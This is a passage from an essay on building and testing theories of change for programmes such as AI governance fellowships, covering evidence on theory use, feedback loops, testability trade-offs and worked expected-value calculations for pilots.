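Theories make no difference in this example, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that they help a great deal. *Using theory to develop and test interventions* (Prestwich, Webb and Conner, 2015) discusses a possible real case, a review of programmes to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables. After the reviewers allowed for study quality, the effects on fruit disappeared and a weak effect on vegetables remained.

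The bias can also make programmes with careful theories look worse than they are, if people write such theories mainly for the hardest problems. In the 2014 analysis, thorough use of theory was only weakly related to a study's rigour, but the programmes may still have differed in funding, staff or difficulty.

For a better test, a funder could offer a randomly chosen half of its new grantees help with finding and checking their weakest assumption, then count how many grantees in each half changed an important part of their plan within six months. If 60 per cent did so with help and 20 per cent without, the test would need about 23 programmes in each half to detect the difference, according to the formula used for fellowships. This would establish only that the method changes decisions, and it would take longer to find out whether the new decisions were better.

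### Naming a theory without using it

In *Theories of Change in Reality* (Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, 2024), a collection by evaluators, Burt Perrin suggests applying the method to itself by asking how a theory of change is supposed to improve a programme. One answer is that staff have to choose activities that fit the theory, measure whether the expected changes happen, and revise the theory if they don't. Here is how many of the 107 health programmes reported doing so.

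| What the researchers reported | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Naming a theory | 107 |
| Linking every technique they used to something in the theory | 11 |
| Measuring something the theory said should change, before and after | 45 |
| Finding statistical evidence that the programme worked in that way | 4 |
| Suggesting a change to the theory because of the results | 3 |

The health evidence is therefore mostly about programmes that cite a theory, so we can learn little from it about programmes that test one. Some of the citations may be only for show. Cummins (2022), in *Explanations for the Cloudy Evidence That Theory Benefits Health Promotion*, notes that some researchers admit to adding a "veneer" of theory to please reviewers.

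The techniques staff take from a theory may matter more than whether they name it. *Systematic review of reviews of intervention components associated with increased effectiveness*, a 2011 overview, found that naming a theory made no difference to how well diet and exercise programmes worked. But programmes did better if they used a group of techniques that one theory recommends: setting specific goals, monitoring progress, giving feedback and reviewing the goals.

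Theories of change for AI governance could easily end up being just for show too, because many people write them to get money. Mary Tangelder, who runs workshops on theories of change, writes in the same collection as Perrin that staff often first meet the idea as a funder's requirement, then rarely look at the document again until an outside evaluator retrieves it. Perrin, who has long promoted the technique, thinks most of the theories he has seen went unused or may even have done harm.

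Funders cause part of this problem when they judge grantees by whether they kept to the original plan, because an organiser who discovers a false assumption then has a reason to keep quiet about it. Tangelder suggests that funders ask applicants to explain in their own words how their activities will lead to the result, and work out the details with them after awarding the grant.

The other remedy is to use the document to make decisions. The Asia Foundation, a development organisation, reviews some of its strategies about every four months. Staff discuss what has happened since the last review, question each part of the theory, and agree on changes before the meeting ends. A funder could check whether grantees use their theory by asking when they last changed it and what the programme did differently as a result.

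### Change isn't always a chain

A causal chain runs in one direction, so it can miss how people react to a programme and to one another. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes this objection to laws that sort AI systems by risk. Such laws assume that regulators can list the harms in advance and that firms will respond predictably. But firms may split up a high-risk system to stay below a legal threshold, or move the risk to their customers, so that compliance rises while the harm continues elsewhere.

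A second paper by Paz, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), draws on data about engineering students. A teachers' strike can have larger effects than it first appears to, because if it delays a course that later courses require, the delay grows and some students never finish. Paz argues that AI regulation has the same features, such as feedback and adaptation. This is an argument by analogy, since the data are about students.

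The objection is right about many diagrams, but a theory of change can include most of Paz's examples. Particular engineers and lawyers do the work of splitting up a system to avoid a rule, so a regulator can predict it and look for it. New York's employers did something similar if they described their hiring software so that the city's law didn't cover it. Paz also wants governments to treat policies as hypotheses to test and revise, which requires somebody to write down what they expect each policy to do.

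Evaluators can also test parts of a change that is too complex to test as a whole. In 2007 Denmark merged 271 municipalities into 98 and moved many public services between levels of government. Houlberg and Rieper describe in *Theories of Change in Reality* how researchers compared merged municipalities with those that hadn't merged. Mergers made administration and road maintenance cheaper, but other costs rose, so the claim that mergers would reduce total spending failed. Residents' trust in local politics fell, although most of the harm to local democracy had disappeared 14 years later. An evaluator who stopped after two years would have missed that recovery.

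Feedback is a more serious problem for the arithmetic, because multiplying the conversion rates assumes that they stay the same. Suppose the invented fellowship places 13 of its 40 fellows in the first year. Offices that like their fellows may then hire more, or former fellows may fill the posts that later ones need. The table assumes that the first effect raises placements by a fifth a year and that the second lowers them by a fifth a year.

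| Theory | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Offices that hire one fellow want more | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Former fellows fill the available posts | 13 | 10 | 8 |

Thirteen placements in the second year would fit all three theories, since luck could change the number by about three. By the third year, the last two theories would be easy to tell apart. The organisers can test a theory with a feedback loop, but they may need three years rather than one.

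### What the alternatives cost

Evaluators have proposed several ways to make theories of change more flexible. Each makes a theory more realistic but also gives the theory's writer more ways to explain away a bad result.

| Adaptation | What it adds | Cost in testability | How to limit the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing theories | Rival accounts of what will happen | Almost any result fits one of them | Give each a probability beforehand, and write down what it rules out |
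| Feedback loops | Effects that grow or shrink over time | One year's result is rarely enough | Predict the direction and size of the change for each year |
| Dated revisions | A theory that keeps up with events | Staff can rewrite a prediction after it fails | Score the old version before writing the new one, and keep both |
| Outcome mapping | Gradual changes in what a programme's direct partners do | It stops well short of the final result, and nothing need count as failure | Set a date by which partners must reach a particular marker |
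| Principles instead of steps | Guidance that staff can adapt to local conditions | It may predict nothing | Name a decision that would breach each principle |

In another essay in the collection, Davies, Mani and Hobson describe an exercise at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that shows how quickly competing theories multiply. In 2021, eleven experts wrote stories about how governments might manage risky biotechnology research over the next four years. They could add a paragraph to anyone's story in each of eight rounds. They completed 11 stories, abandoned 20, and rated few of the stories both likely and desirable.

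The exercise is a good way to discover assumptions that one planner would miss. But with 11 stories, at least one is likely to resemble the truth, so a match would prove little. A programme could use the exercise to generate ideas, then choose the two or three that would lead it to act differently.

Principles are the hardest to test. Patricia Rogers recommends considering them for complex settings and cites the Global Alliance for the Future of Food. Its theory is that food systems change when diverse actions and networks intersect and build momentum towards tipping points. If nothing changes, the alliance can always say that the tipping point hasn't come yet.

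### Numbers that look too exact

Rogers also worries that boxes and arrows imply more precision than anyone has. Probabilities can make this worse. The estimate that the fellowship adds 1.6 people to the field came from five guesses, and a funder might wrongly prefer another fellowship with an estimate of 1.9. If employers would have failed to find someone as good 50 per cent of the time, rather than 40, the first estimate would rise to 2.0 and reverse the ranking.

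An organiser who leaves out the numbers and says that fellows are "likely" to find posts and "likely" to make a difference there is still guessing, and nobody can see how the guesses combine. It is better to keep the numbers and use the estimate only for decisions that would be the same across most of its range. If even optimistic guesses gave 0.2, for example, the organisers could reasonably stop.

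Rogers also warns against choosing indicators too early, so the organisers should be readier to replace a measure than to move a threshold.

### When AI changes faster than the test

A fellowship might train people to check AI companies' safety reports, but AI systems could take over that work before anyone has measured whether the training helped. If there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a change like this makes a test's result irrelevant, a result that takes six months has an 84 per cent chance of still being useful when it arrives. The chance falls to 49 per cent for a result that takes two years and 17 per cent for one that takes five.

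This is a strong argument against slow tests, but it supports using quick ones. Organisers can ask hiring managers this month whether they still expect to need junior staff next year. Organisers can also give each assumption in the register an expiry date. For example, the assumption that offices want people who can read safety reports might need checking every four months, while the assumption that legislators have little time could probably wait several years.

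Some steps will always outlast the assumptions they depend on. Organisers have to rely on argument for those steps and avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse.

### How much testing to pay for

How much to spend on testing depends mainly on whether the programme will cost more than about $1 million, whether it would be hard to undo within a year, and whether its organisers plan to expand it or have others copy it. The $1 million threshold is arbitrary, and a small funder might set it lower.

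| Number of yes answers | Reasonable amount of testing |
|---|---|
| None | Write the chain, spend a day checking the weakest assumption, and count one behaviour afterwards |
| One | Also set dated thresholds, and have an outsider score the results |
| Two or three | Also run a pilot, with a comparison group if possible, before the main commitment |

Suppose an organiser runs a $20,000 evening course on AI for 15 legislative staff. The course is cheap, it would be easy to stop, and nobody plans to expand it. The organiser could phone five of the staff beforehand to ask when they would use the training, and three months later ask all 15 for one piece of work in which they used it. This would take about three days, whereas a randomised trial would cost more than the course.

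Suppose a $30 million plan to open the fellowship in ten countries has a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 50 per cent chance of producing benefits worth $60 million. Suppose also that a one-year pilot would catch a bad plan 70 per cent of the time but wrongly stop a good one 10 per cent of the time.

Expected saving from stopping a bad plan = 0.5 × 0.7 × $30 million = $10.5 million

Expected loss from stopping a good plan = 0.5 × 0.1 × ($60 million − $30 million) = $1.5 million

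The pilot is therefore worth up to $9 million before allowing for the delay. If waiting a year would reduce a good plan's benefits by a fifth, the expected loss from delay is 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 million, or $5.4 million. That leaves $3.6 million, so a $1 million pilot would be a good investment. A two-year pilot that reduced a good plan's benefits by two-fifths would not be a good investment, because the expected loss would rise to $10.8 million, which is more than the $9 million the pilot is worth. The organisers could reduce the loss by opening in two countries straight away and using those as the pilot.
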